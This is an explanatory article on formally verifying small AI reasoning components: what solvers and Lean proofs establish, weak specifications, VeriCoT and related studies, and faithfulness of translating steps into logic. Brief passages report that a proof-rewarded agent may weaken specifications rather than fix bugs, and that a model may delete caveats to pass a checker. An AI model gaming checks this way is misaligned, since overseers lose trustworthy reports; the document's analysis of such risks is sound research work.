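# Formal verification of small AI reasoning components: what can be proved and what stays unguaranteed

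## What does it mean to verify a small reasoning component?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a precisely described object has a precisely stated property. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes in software. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes what it would take to extend the method to AI. One obstacle is writing down the property. For instance, it is unclear what mathematical statement would specify what the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects must do.

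Verification is more manageable for a component, which is a small, self-contained piece of AI reasoning such as a written reasoning step, a small neural network or a short program.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often write out their reasoning before answering. A reasoning step is one statement in that text, presented as following from what came before. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a question about eligibility for benefits: Charlie was born in 2005, so Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023. Verifying the step means proving that its conclusion must be true if the statements it rests on are true.

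A neural network is a long calculation whose numerical settings come from training on examples. A small one might read handwritten digits, and its users would want the answer to stay the same when a picture changes slightly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a typical problem from an annual contest between verification tools. The problem has one digit-reading network, one picture, a limit ε on how far the picture may change, and a time limit. The tool must either prove that the network gives the right digit for every picture within ε of the original or find one for which it does not.

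Language models also write programs. If a user asks for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, verifying that function means proving that it returns the larger one for every pair.

### The form of a verification result

Results about all three kinds of component have the same conditional form:

If the formal model matches the real component and the listed assumptions hold, the component meets its specification for every input in a stated set.

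The specification states precisely the property to be proved. The proof is about the formal model, a mathematical description of the component. The formal model differs from both the AI model and the component as it runs on a computer. For Charlie's age, it is a logical formula, and for the digit reader, it is the mathematical function that the network computes. Seshia and colleagues describe verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property, and outputs yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a specific case in which the property fails. The environment model contains many of the listed assumptions.

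Hoare (1969) used this conditional form in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which introduced the notation P{Q}R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. Hoare noted that this guarantees nothing about a program that runs forever, and that it holds only if the language and machine on which the program runs obey the axioms used in the proof.

A program that has been proved correct can still fail if the machine running it breaks the proof's assumptions, as a well-known bug in binary search shows. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. Jon Bentley published a version in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, proved it correct and tested it. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it had contained an error for two decades, and that Bloch's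 own version in the Java library had the same one. Both programs found the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and halving the sum. Bentley's proof holds for unbounded integers, but a standard Java integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. The search can therefore fail on lists of about a billion elements or more.

Formal models can also contain plain mistakes. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026), researchers used AI agents to prove a theorem about the correctness of a small operating system, starting from an existing formal description of the processor. While doing this, they found and fixed a bug in that description.

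The result also applies only to inputs in the stated set. A proof about one picture of a seven and everything within ε of it doesn't show how the network treats sevens outside that range. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a similar limit for OSS-Verify, a project that uses an existing test program for a software library as the specification. The resulting proof covers exactly the calls that the test program makes to the library, and other programs may call it differently.

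### Proof and testing

Testing runs the component on some inputs and checks the results. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) explained why this can be inadequate even for a very simple device, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of such integers, and although one multiplication took only tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any practical test would therefore cover a negligible fraction of the pairs and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show "their absence".

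That is slightly too strong, because a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying every one, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes. But finite sets are often enormous, as the multiplier shows, and many components have infinitely many possible inputs.

A proof uses the structure of the component to avoid checking inputs one by one. Someone who knows how a program arrives at its result can reason about "the two inputs" without specifying their values, so one argument covers every pair. However, that argument is about a formal model. A test runs the real component, with its real integers and hardware, so it can expose a mismatch with the model that no proof about the model would show. The xv6 researchers therefore ran conformance tests on their hardware model, while noting that these tests don't prove it correct for all possible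 cases. Bloch also concluded that programmers have to both prove and test.

### Entailment, solvers and proof assistants

The central logical notion is entailment. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. Charlie's birth year alone entails nothing about Charlie's age, because a computer has no built-in knowledge of how the two are related. Feng and colleagues' system adds the missing premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. With a birth year of 2005 and a current year of 2023, the two premises together entail that Charlie is at most 18.

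The premises contradict the claim that Charlie is 20. Feng and colleagues write that the added premise contradicts the claim that Charlie is at most 15, but that premise gives only an upper limit on age. A Charlie aged 12 would satisfy every formula, so the claim is consistent with the premises, though it does not follow from them. A human reader rejects it at once because someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023, but the formulas do not include that fact.

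An SMT solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic can all be true together. (The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories".) A widely used one is Z3, from Microsoft Research. To prove an entailment with it, one gives it the premises together with the *negation* of the conclusion, as the tutorial *Getting Started with Z3* explains. For Charlie the formulas would be:

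- birth year = 2005
- age in 2023 ≤ 2023 − birth year
- age in 2023 > 18

If Z3 returns "unsat", no values make all three true. The premises therefore entail the conclusion, because the conclusion can't fail when they hold. If Z3 returns "sat", the values it found are a counterexample.

For the many theorems that a solver cannot settle unaided, people and increasingly AI systems write proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq that checks the proofs mechanically. A proof assistant includes a large amount of software that helps construct proofs, but a small core, called the kernel, decides whether to accept each one. Lean's reference manual separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means, and the kernel settles only the first.

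A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it can settle every claim of the kind it handles. A checker that rejected everything would be sound but useless. PyRAT's developers say their tool, which is one of those in the neural network contest, is both sound and complete in a limited domain. It is sound because the range of outputs it calculates always contains every output the network can produce. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, it is also complete because it will reach a true or false result given enough time. The contest's scoring suggests that the field cares much more about soundness than completeness. A correct result earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and failing to reach a result scores zero.

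The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. *What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually frank list for seL4, the verified core of an operating system. The list includes about 340 lines of low-level code in the version for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware. The developers also assume that their proof assistant checked the proof correctly, but advise readers to worry about the other assumptions first. The specification belongs in the trusted base too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, points out that a misstated theorem passes the proof assistant's kernel "while establishing nothing".

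### Why a solver may return "unknown"

Z3 has a third output, "unknown", and sometimes it never stops. This is partly because no procedure can give a correct answer for every formula of certain kinds. Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, a page of the Z3 guide, gives the example of formulas that multiply whole-number variables together. Any solver will fail on some of these, although it may do well on many.

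A small detail can make a solvable problem unsolvable. Alfred Tarski showed that a procedure exists for deciding whether formulas that add and multiply real numbers are true. Jovanović (2026), in *Nonlinear Arithmetic with SMTLIB Division is Undecidable*, proves that no such procedure exists under the rules of SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers. Those rules allow division by zero and leave its result open, which makes it possible to express problems about whole numbers in formulas about real numbers.

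More mundane causes of failure are common in practice. Verus checks Rust programs by passing formulas to Z3, and its *SMT solving and automation* lists reasons it may fail to prove a true statement. Proving a claim about all elements of an infinite collection may require a step that the solver does not find. A loop may need an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass, which Z3 cannot in general find on its own. Or a proof may exist but take longer than the time limit set by the developers.

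"Unknown" therefore describes the outcome of the solver's search, whereas "false" is a result about the claim. A false claim has a counterexample, which anyone can check. When tools in the neural network contest disagree, Kaulen and colleagues accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies an input that makes the network break the property when they run it. An "unknown" result provides no counterexample to check. Treating it as false will reject good reasoning, and treating it as true gives up soundness. "Unknown" also differs from the verdict on "Charlie is at most 15", where the solver finished its search and established that the premises neither prove the claim nor rule it out.

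### A worked example: the larger of two numbers

Suppose someone asks for a function that takes two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger. A natural specification is that the result must be at least a and at least b. Now suppose the function returns |a| + |b|, which drops any minus signs from the two numbers and then adds them.

This function meets the specification, even though it returns 8 for 3 and 5. A number is never greater than its absolute value, so |a| ≥ a, and adding |b|, which is never negative, cannot make the total smaller. The result is therefore at least a, and by the same argument it is at least b. A solver searching for a pair in which |a| + |b| is less than a or less than b would find none.

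Lecture slides from the University of Washington use this example to warn students about weak specifications, and fix it by also requiring the result to equal a or b. The pair 3 and 5 is then a counterexample, since 8 is neither. The obvious program, which returns a if a ≥ b and b otherwise, satisfies both conditions. If a ≥ b, the result is a, which is at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them. Otherwise, b is greater than a, and the same holds for b.

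Only the correct answer satisfies the repaired specification. If a is greater than b, the result can't be b, because it must be at least a, so it must be a. The same reasoning applies if b is greater. If the numbers are equal, there is only one candidate. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a sample file for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, contains a machine-checked proof of the same fact for the largest element of a list.

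Both proofs were correct, but the specification changed. A proof checker could not have detected the problem with the weak one, because the word "larger" appeared in the request but not in the formulas. A few tests might have missed it too, because |a| + |b| gives the correct answer whenever one number is zero and neither is negative, as with 0 and 5. The danger grows when an AI system writes both the program and the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

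Even the weak guarantee depends on the formal model. The argument above used mathematical integers, which are also what Z3's integer type represents, according to its guide. But suppose the function uses signed 32-bit integers that wrap around, as in Bloch's binary search, and a and b are both 2³⁰. Their sum is 2³¹, one more than the largest 32-bit value, so the function returns −2³¹, which is smaller than either input. The program that compares a with b and returns one of them performs no addition, so it cannot overflow this way.

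### Where a guarantee can fail

A guarantee about a component can fail in four places:

- **The statement:** the specification, or the translation of a sentence into logic, may mean something other than what people intended.
- **The checker:** a bug in the solver or the kernel may let a false claim through.
- **The joining of parts:** components that each pass on their own may rest on assumptions that do not fit together.
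- **The world:** the running component may differ from its formal model, or may receive inputs outside the stated set.

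## How is a written reasoning step checked, and what does a pass establish?

Solvers and proof assistants cannot read English, so checking a written step begins with a translation. A language model turns the sentence into a formula, a task that researchers call autoformalization, and a logical tool then works on the formula. VeriCoT, the system that Feng and colleagues built, does this for prose about tax law, biomedicine and logic puzzles. It keeps a list of established statements, which is empty at the start, and takes the steps in order. For each step it does the following:

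1. Translate the step. A language model writes it as a formula for the solver Z3, using the names and relations it has already defined. If these are not enough, the model defines new ones and tries again, up to three times.
2. Test for contradiction. Z3 checks whether the established statements entail the opposite of the formula.
3. Test for entailment. Z3 checks whether the established statements entail the formula itself. If they do, the step passes.
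4. Look for missing premises. If neither test settles the matter, a language model proposes extra premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, discards any that conflict with the established statements, and repeats the entailment test.
5. Judge the premises. This stage is optional. A language model considers whether each premise attributed to a document really comes from it, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable.

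A whole chain of reasoning passes only if every step in it does.

The tests for conflict are essential because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. Z3 can't find a case where such premises are all true and the conclusion is false, so without these tests any step from them would pass.

Language models often keep reasoning from premises that contradict each other. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 800 questions with explicitly contradictory premises. The model was supposed to stop and answer "false", and did so 56% of the time. In a typical failure, it noted that B was false, then concluded B from "A" and "A implies B". That inference is valid, and answering "false" is only the benchmark's convention, but checking the inference alone would not reveal that the premises were contradictory.

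### The benefits example

Answering the question about Charlie's benefits takes four steps. In the formulas below, ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some".

| Written step | Formula | Premise that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | The same formula, from the question |
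| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), from common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | ∀x: (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y: (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x) | The same rule with "< 21" in place of "≤ 18", from the source document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | Qualifies(charlie) | None needed |

At the first step, the list of established statements is empty, so nothing entails the formula. The language model finds the same facts in the question and adds them as a premise, so the step passes. The second step passes after the model adds the common-sense premise about age.

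The third step states a narrower rule than the document does. The document's rule entails it, since anyone aged at most 18 is also under 21. The fourth step follows from what is already on the list. Charlie is at most 18 and lives with Bob, who is Charlie's parent, so the rule applies with Charlie as x and Bob as y. The last formula leaves out the year, although the sentence was about 2023. This omission doesn't matter here because the rule itself refers to ages in 2023.

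### Three reasons for failure

When a step fails, VeriCoT gives one of three reasons: contradiction, ungrounded or untranslatable.

*Contradiction* means that the established statements entail the opposite of the step. "Charlie does not qualify" would get this verdict as the fourth step. In another example, about delivering drugs through connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, the written reasoning stated that the pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and then that they let through large therapeutic molecules. These statements contradicted each other only because the language model had added a common-sense premise that every such large molecule weighs more than 1,000 daltons. The verdict therefore depended on that premise being true.

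*Ungrounded* means VeriCoT found no contradiction but also no premises that would entail the step. "Charlie is at most 15" is ungrounded because the age premise sets only an upper limit, although Feng and colleagues list the step as a contradiction. Suppose the language model also supplied the lower limit, that a person's age is at least the year minus the birth year minus one. Charlie would then be at least 17, and the step would be false. The published algorithm would still label the step ungrounded, because it tests for contradiction before it generates new premises and does not repeat the test afterwards.

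An ungrounded step may thus be false, and the source document may even contradict it. In a puzzle about animals, one step was the claim that the only eating relationship was between the mouse and the tiger, but the puzzle's text also has a rabbit that eats a dog. VeriCoT had not extracted that sentence as a premise, so it reported the step as ungrounded. The final answer was still correct because the rest of the argument did not need the claim.

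*Untranslatable* means that the language model could not write the step as a formula of the kind that VeriCoT supports. For example, one step in a tax question included the phrase "there might be jurisdictional implications". A human lawyer might consider that careful reasoning, but the supported logic cannot express that something is merely possible.

### Checking steps with a proof assistant

For mathematics, a proof assistant can replace the solver. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write each step of a solution as a theorem in Lean. The theorem's assumptions come from the problem and the earlier steps, and its conclusion is the new step's claim. A second language model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then tries to prove the theorem up to 16 times, and Lean checks each attempt.

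In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step to check is that the original price was $36. The theorem assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and that it equals 0.4 times the original price, and concludes that the original price is 36. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but not that "60% off" means multiplying by 0.4. GPT-4o introduced that interpretation when it wrote the assumptions.

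Each step ends in one of four states:

- it needs no verification
- the translation failed
- the translation succeeded and the prover found a proof
- the translation succeeded but the prover found no proof

GPT-4o itself selects the steps that need no verification. Its instructions are to exempt only simple, intuitive steps and to check all numerical operations. A step in the fourth state may be wrong, but it has not been disproved. GPT-4o may have mistranslated a correct step into an unprovable theorem, or the prover may have run out of attempts.

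Liu and colleagues ran this process on 43,652 steps that Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, wrote while solving competition problems. GPT-4o produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 of the steps (70.6%), and the prover proved 25,017 of those statements (81.2%). Proofs therefore covered about 57% of all steps. The link between proofs and right answers was weak. Of the steps with a proof, 56.7% came from solutions with the correct answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps where the prover failed.

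Because of this noise, Safe does not reject a solution when a proof is missing. It feeds the sequence of states into a very small neural network, which scores the whole solution. It then combines this score with one from a process reward model, a language model trained to rate reasoning steps. Safe used the combined score to pick one of five answers by Llama 3.1 to each problem in the standard MATH-500 set. The chosen answer was correct for 60.0% of problems, compared with 58.1% using the best process reward model alone and 55.1% using the formal states alone. A single answer was correct 49.1% of the time.

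This is a useful gain, although the method needs roughly four to eight times as many language model calls as a process reward model does. The proofs of individual steps are real, but the choice of answer depends on a statistical score, so it carries no guarantee.

### Checking claims about code

Reasoning about code seems easier to check than reasoning about prose, because a programming language already gives code an exact meaning. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) checked explanations by an AI agent that could search a codebase and read its files. They defined an explanation as correct if the code's behavior entails the agent's claims and those claims entail the answer to the question.

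The paper tests only the second condition and leaves the first to future work. A language model converts the agent's explanation into a list of formal facts, such as "this variable has no initial value at line 375", and a logic program checks whether those facts support the answer. A pass therefore shows that the explanation supports the answer, but the agent may still have misdescribed line 375.

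In the first experiment, the agent explained 20 bugs in which a program used memory before storing anything there. A language model converted each explanation into facts, and the explanation passed if those facts included a variable with no initial value, a path along which that value travels, and a place where the program uses it. The agent explained each bug five times, and human judges considered 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed 18 of the valid explanations and none of the 12 invalid ones. It missed valid explanations mainly because the language model left out facts during conversion. When the researchers ran the conversion five times and pooled the results, the checker confirmed 36 explanations, covering 13 of the 20 bugs.

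In the second experiment, the agent judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It was wrong about 8 of 20 pairs, and the checker caught 6 of these errors. In one pair, both versions had a loop that read a character from a string and checked that the position was within the string, but they did so in opposite orders. The version that reads first can read memory outside the string. The agent declared the versions equivalent, but the checker found that they differed in which condition controlled which operation.

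The checker caught six of the eight errors, but it heavily favored the answer "not equivalent". It treats functions with different names as different functions, and it could not match a `switch` statement with an equivalent series of `if` statements. Eight of the 20 pairs were equivalent, and it recognized only three of them. All six errors it caught were false claims of equivalence, so a program that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught them too.

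### Checking answers against a company's rules

Amazon sells a service of this type called Automated Reasoning checks, described in *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), a post on the company's site for startups. The customer uploads a policy document, such as a bank's lending criteria. The service extracts variables and if-then rules from it, and the customer can review them before use. The rules are therefore fixed in advance, whereas VeriCoT has a language model find premises during the check.

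Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional mortgage. Language models translate this into three assignments: a down payment of 30,000, a price of 350,000 and a mortgage type of "conventional". One of the bank's rules is that a mortgage with a down payment below 20% of the price is not conventional. The solver calculates a down payment of 8.57%, finds that the rule is broken, and returns "invalid" with a trace that identifies the rule.

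That rule can be used only to show that a mortgage does not qualify. If the customer put down $87,500, or 25%, a conventional mortgage would be consistent with the rule, but the rule would not entail that the customer qualifies for one. Proving that would require a policy rule that states sufficient conditions for qualifying.

To guard against bad translations, several language models translate the same text in parallel. If their translations are not equivalent, the service returns "ambiguous" and two possible readings. This protects against random errors, but not against a misreading that all the models share.

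Amazon advertises "up to 99 percent verification accuracy". Buliani and colleagues explain in a post that, on a set of questions from Carnegie Mellon University, more than 99% of the answers that the service marked "valid" were valid. The post does not give the share of answers that got a definite verdict, and a service could reach 99% by giving very few definite verdicts. The checks only return their findings to the customer's application, which decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask for clarification.

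### What a pass establishes

Depending on what the formula expresses, a pass can establish five kinds of fact:

- Entailment: the conclusion must be true if the premises are, as with Charlie's benefits.
- Consistency: the statements can all be true together. This is much weaker than entailment.
- Arithmetic: 14.40 divided by 0.4 is 36.
- Case coverage: an argument that splits into cases has left none out. One of the Lean proofs from Safe shows that |x + 4|·|x − 1| + |x + 4|·|x + 5| is zero exactly when x is −4. It splits the real numbers by whether x + 4, x − 1 and x + 5 are positive or negative, and deals with every combination.
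- That an example meets its conditions: if a problem asks for a whole number x with 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9, a checker can confirm that 5 works. Showing that no other number works is a separate claim.

A pass does not establish that the premises are true. Feng and colleagues note that a valid argument can start from the premise that the sky is purple, which is why VeriCoT has a language model judge its premises. Depending on the set of questions, the judge found that between 87% and 96% of the premises taken from documents were really in them. It accepted between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises, with the lowest rate on tax law. These results are one model's assessments of another model's output, not proofs. A pass also does not establish that the formula means the same as the original sentence. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, it rated about a fifth of Safe's Lean statements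 as a poor or only fair match for the original step.

Checkers also differ on whether a step must follow from the reasons it gives. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A. A step concludes C from B and "A implies B". Those two reasons don't entail C, since A and B could be true and C false, but the three premises do. The checker in that paper tests only the stated reasons, so it marks the step wrong. VeriCoT tests the step against everything it has established and then searches for whatever is missing, so it could pass the same step.

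*Prove What You Can* (2026) also checks each step from its cited reasons alone, but when the system cannot translate or prove a step, it leaves that step out of the verified set and does not count it as evidence against the model. This is appropriate because failures often originate in the translation or the prover. The paper uses the share of steps that remain as an indicator of the answer's reliability.

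An argument can be unfinished even if every step in it is correct. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that checks students' written proofs with Lean. Experts reviewed 137 of the proofs and found that 24, or 18%, contained only correct steps but were unfinished.

### How often reasoning passes

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three sets of questions: ProofWriter (small logic puzzles), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts as sources), and SARA (questions about tax law). Coverage is the share of reasoning chains that passed, and precision is the share of those that ended in the correct answer. The last column is calculated from the other three results.

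| | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when the chain failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

Precision has to be compared with the model's accuracy, because a verifier that passed chains at random would have a precision equal to that accuracy. On the logic puzzles, VeriCoT passed about 181 chains, and about 170 of them gave the right answer, compared with about 137 in a random selection of the same size.

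The evidence from the other two sets is much weaker. On BioASQ, about 86 chains passed, with only two or three more right answers than a random selection would contain. On SARA, about 56 passed, with about four more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. A failure was also almost uninformative on both sets, since the model was right about as often when its chain failed as it was overall.

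This pattern makes sense because ProofWriter's puzzles consist of explicit facts and rules that translate easily into logic, while medical abstracts and tax questions leave more premises unstated. Without the stage that generates premises, coverage fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Most passes therefore depend on premises that a language model found or made up.

Precision here measures final answers, so it is only indirect evidence about the steps. A chain can reach the right answer through a bad step, as the animal puzzle shows, and a multiple-choice answer can be right by luck. These tests also ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which Anthropic released in 2024. Newer models may translate more steps and choose better premises, so the low coverage may not be a fixed limit of the method.

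### Does checking improve the models?

A verifier can also provide feedback. When a chain failed, Feng and colleagues showed the model the formulas, the premises and the reasons for failure, and asked it to revise its reasoning. Coverage rose on all three datasets, from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy changed little, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on SARA.

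The revisions made the reasoning easier to verify but did not make the answers much better. That may still be useful to a lawyer or doctor who wants to see every premise of an argument. But a model can raise its pass rate by deleting whatever the checker cannot handle. In the tax example, the chain passed after the model responded to the "untranslatable" verdict by removing the sentence about jurisdiction. That answer did not need the sentence, but the model would have the same incentive to remove a caveat that mattered.

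Training on verified reasoning produced modest gains in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, was trained on reasoning chains from Claude. On ProofWriter, training on randomly chosen chains left its accuracy at about 47%, while training on chains that VeriCoT had passed raised it to 51.1%. On BioASQ, accuracy was 78.5% with random chains and 79.7% with verified ones. A further round of training taught the model to prefer chains that passed over chains that failed. This raised coverage by about four points on both datasets but changed accuracy by less than one point.

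#### Formal labels for training a judge

Kamoi and colleagues avoid the translation problem by starting with tasks already in formal notation. In their method, FoVer, language models write formal solutions, and either Z3 or the proof assistant Isabelle labels each step correct or incorrect. They used 40,000 steps, half labeled correct and half incorrect, to train process reward models, which then rated reasoning written in ordinary language.

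The training carried over well to finding errors in written mathematics. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect separation of right steps from wrong ones, the score of a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 67.4 to 77.3, and that of one based on Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 75.9 to 85.8. The gain was smaller when the judges had to choose the best of seven solutions to a mathematics problem. Average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama judge and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen judge.

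Formal tools produce the labels, but the judge trained on them is a neural network and can still be wrong. It also learned some of the tools' strictness. In the problem about x/7, a solution rounded the upper limit from 5.444… to 5.44. The rounding didn't change the answer, 5, but the trained judge cut the step's score from 1.00 to 0.68.

#### Rewarding verified steps

A more direct approach is to reward a model during training whenever its reasoning passes. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on logic problems. They first rewarded only correct final answers. On a hard set of problems, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share with both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%.

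They then had the model write Lean proofs alongside its reasoning, and gave the full reward only when the answer was correct and every step passed. The model received the full reward on 13.77% of the hard problems and 4.35% of an even harder set, so it rarely got a signal it could learn from. The few proofs that Lean accepted were typically a single call to `simp`, a general-purpose simplification command, and had little to do with the written argument. This may be a limit of small models, since Chen and colleagues note that progress in writing formal proofs has mostly come from much larger ones.

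Their remedy, PRoSFI, requires less of the model. After each written step, the model fills in a short structured record with an identifier, the earlier statements that the step depends on, its conclusion as a formula, and the logical rule it uses. An automated prover, rather than the model, then tries to prove the conclusion from those statements. Each step may depend on at most four earlier statements, which keeps the individual problems easy. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1.

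With this reward, 93.0% of answers on the hard set were correct, and 76.1% were correct with sound reasoning. On the harder set, 56.1% had sound reasoning, compared with 11.9% for the model trained on final answers alone. This is the clearest evidence so far that checking steps can improve the reasoning itself as well as its pass rate.

There are two reasons for caution. The problems came with their premises already in formal notation, so the model did not have to interpret ordinary prose, which is where VeriCoT loses most of its coverage. The formulas in the records also may not cover everything in the written argument, so a chain can earn the full reward and still contain a flaw. Chen and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judge the soundness of the reasoning instead of relying on the prover's verdicts.

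## Does the formal statement mean what the step said?

In VeriCoT, Safe and Amazon's checks, the solver or kernel tests only a language model's translation of a sentence into logic. Its verdict applies to the written step only if the translation is faithful, meaning that the formula has the same meaning as the sentence, including any errors. If a step claims that 2 × 54 = 118, the faithful formula is also 2 × 54 = 118, and the checker should reject it.

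Before anyone tries to prove a statement, Lean can verify that it is well typed, but not that it is the statement the user intended (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, *Beyond Compilation*, 2026). Well typed roughly means that every operation applies to the right kind of object.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural attempt to write this in Lean is:

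∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, although it compiles.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because no proof of it could pass the kernel. A mistranslation into a *true* statement is more dangerous, since the proof then succeeds. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but someone who heard only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily think it does.

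*ProofGate* found a similar gap in an audit of 635 proofs by two AI provers. Lean accepted all of them, but a language model used to compare meanings flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's items from one standard test as misaligned.

### Statements that are too strong or too weak

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, list four common mistranslations that Lean's type checking does not catch:

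- swapping "for every" and "there is", so that "every number has a larger one" becomes "one number is larger than every other"
- leaving out an assumption
- making the conclusion more general than the original
- changing the type of an object, for instance from real numbers to rational ones

In a pilot study, these accounted for 94% of the mistranslations that people found.

The effect of a mistranslation on the verdict depends on whether the formal statement is too strong or too weak. If it is too strong, it entails the original claim but is not entailed by it, so a proof of the formal statement also proves the original claim, but a counterexample does not refute the original. If it is too weak, a counterexample refutes the original claim, but a proof does not prove it. The specification satisfied by |a| + |b| was too weak.

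### Testing translators with broken steps

One way to measure faithfulness is to compare translations with reference versions written by people, but these are expensive and usually cover only correct statements. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, instead tested whether translation preserves the difference between right and wrong. They distinguish three ways in which a well-formed translation can be unfaithful:

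- **Error induction:** the step is valid, but the formal statement is false.
- **Silent correction:** the step is invalid, but the formal statement is true.
- **Semantic drift:** the formal statement is true or false as it should be, but means something else.

A proof assistant can detect error induction and silent correction without a reference translation. If the prover proves the negation of a statement translated from a valid step, the translator introduced an error. If the prover proves a statement translated from an invalid step, the translator removed an error. This test does not detect semantic drift, so a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

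The researchers began with 1,179 AI-written solutions to mathematics problems. Human experts had marked the solutions as free of errors, and the problems ranged from grade school to olympiad level. GPT-5.2 divided the solutions into steps and recorded which earlier steps each one relied on. After removing statements such as "let x = 5", which make no claim to check, the researchers had 12,784 steps.

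GPT-5.2 then wrote a broken version of each step, with instructions to change as little as possible and make the error look like a plausible slip. On average, three language models judged that 97.8% of the changes made the step invalid. Human annotators checked a sample of 219 and agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments 95.9% of the time.

Eight translators turned the steps, both original and broken, into Lean statements. An AI prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, then tried to prove each statement and its negation. Cornish and colleagues calculated three rates for each translator:

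- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of original steps whose formal statement the prover refuted
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of broken steps whose formal statement it proved
- the failure rate, the share of all inputs, original and broken, for which the translator produced no valid Lean statement

They combined these into a lower bound on how often the translator is unfaithful:

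lower bound = ½ FNR + ½ FPR + failure rate

The formula halves FNR and FPR because each covers only half of the inputs. Suppose a translator receives 100 original steps and 100 broken ones. The prover refutes 4 of the original steps and proves 30 of the broken ones, and the translator fails on 10 of the 200 inputs. The lower bound is 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.22, or 44 failures in 200 inputs.

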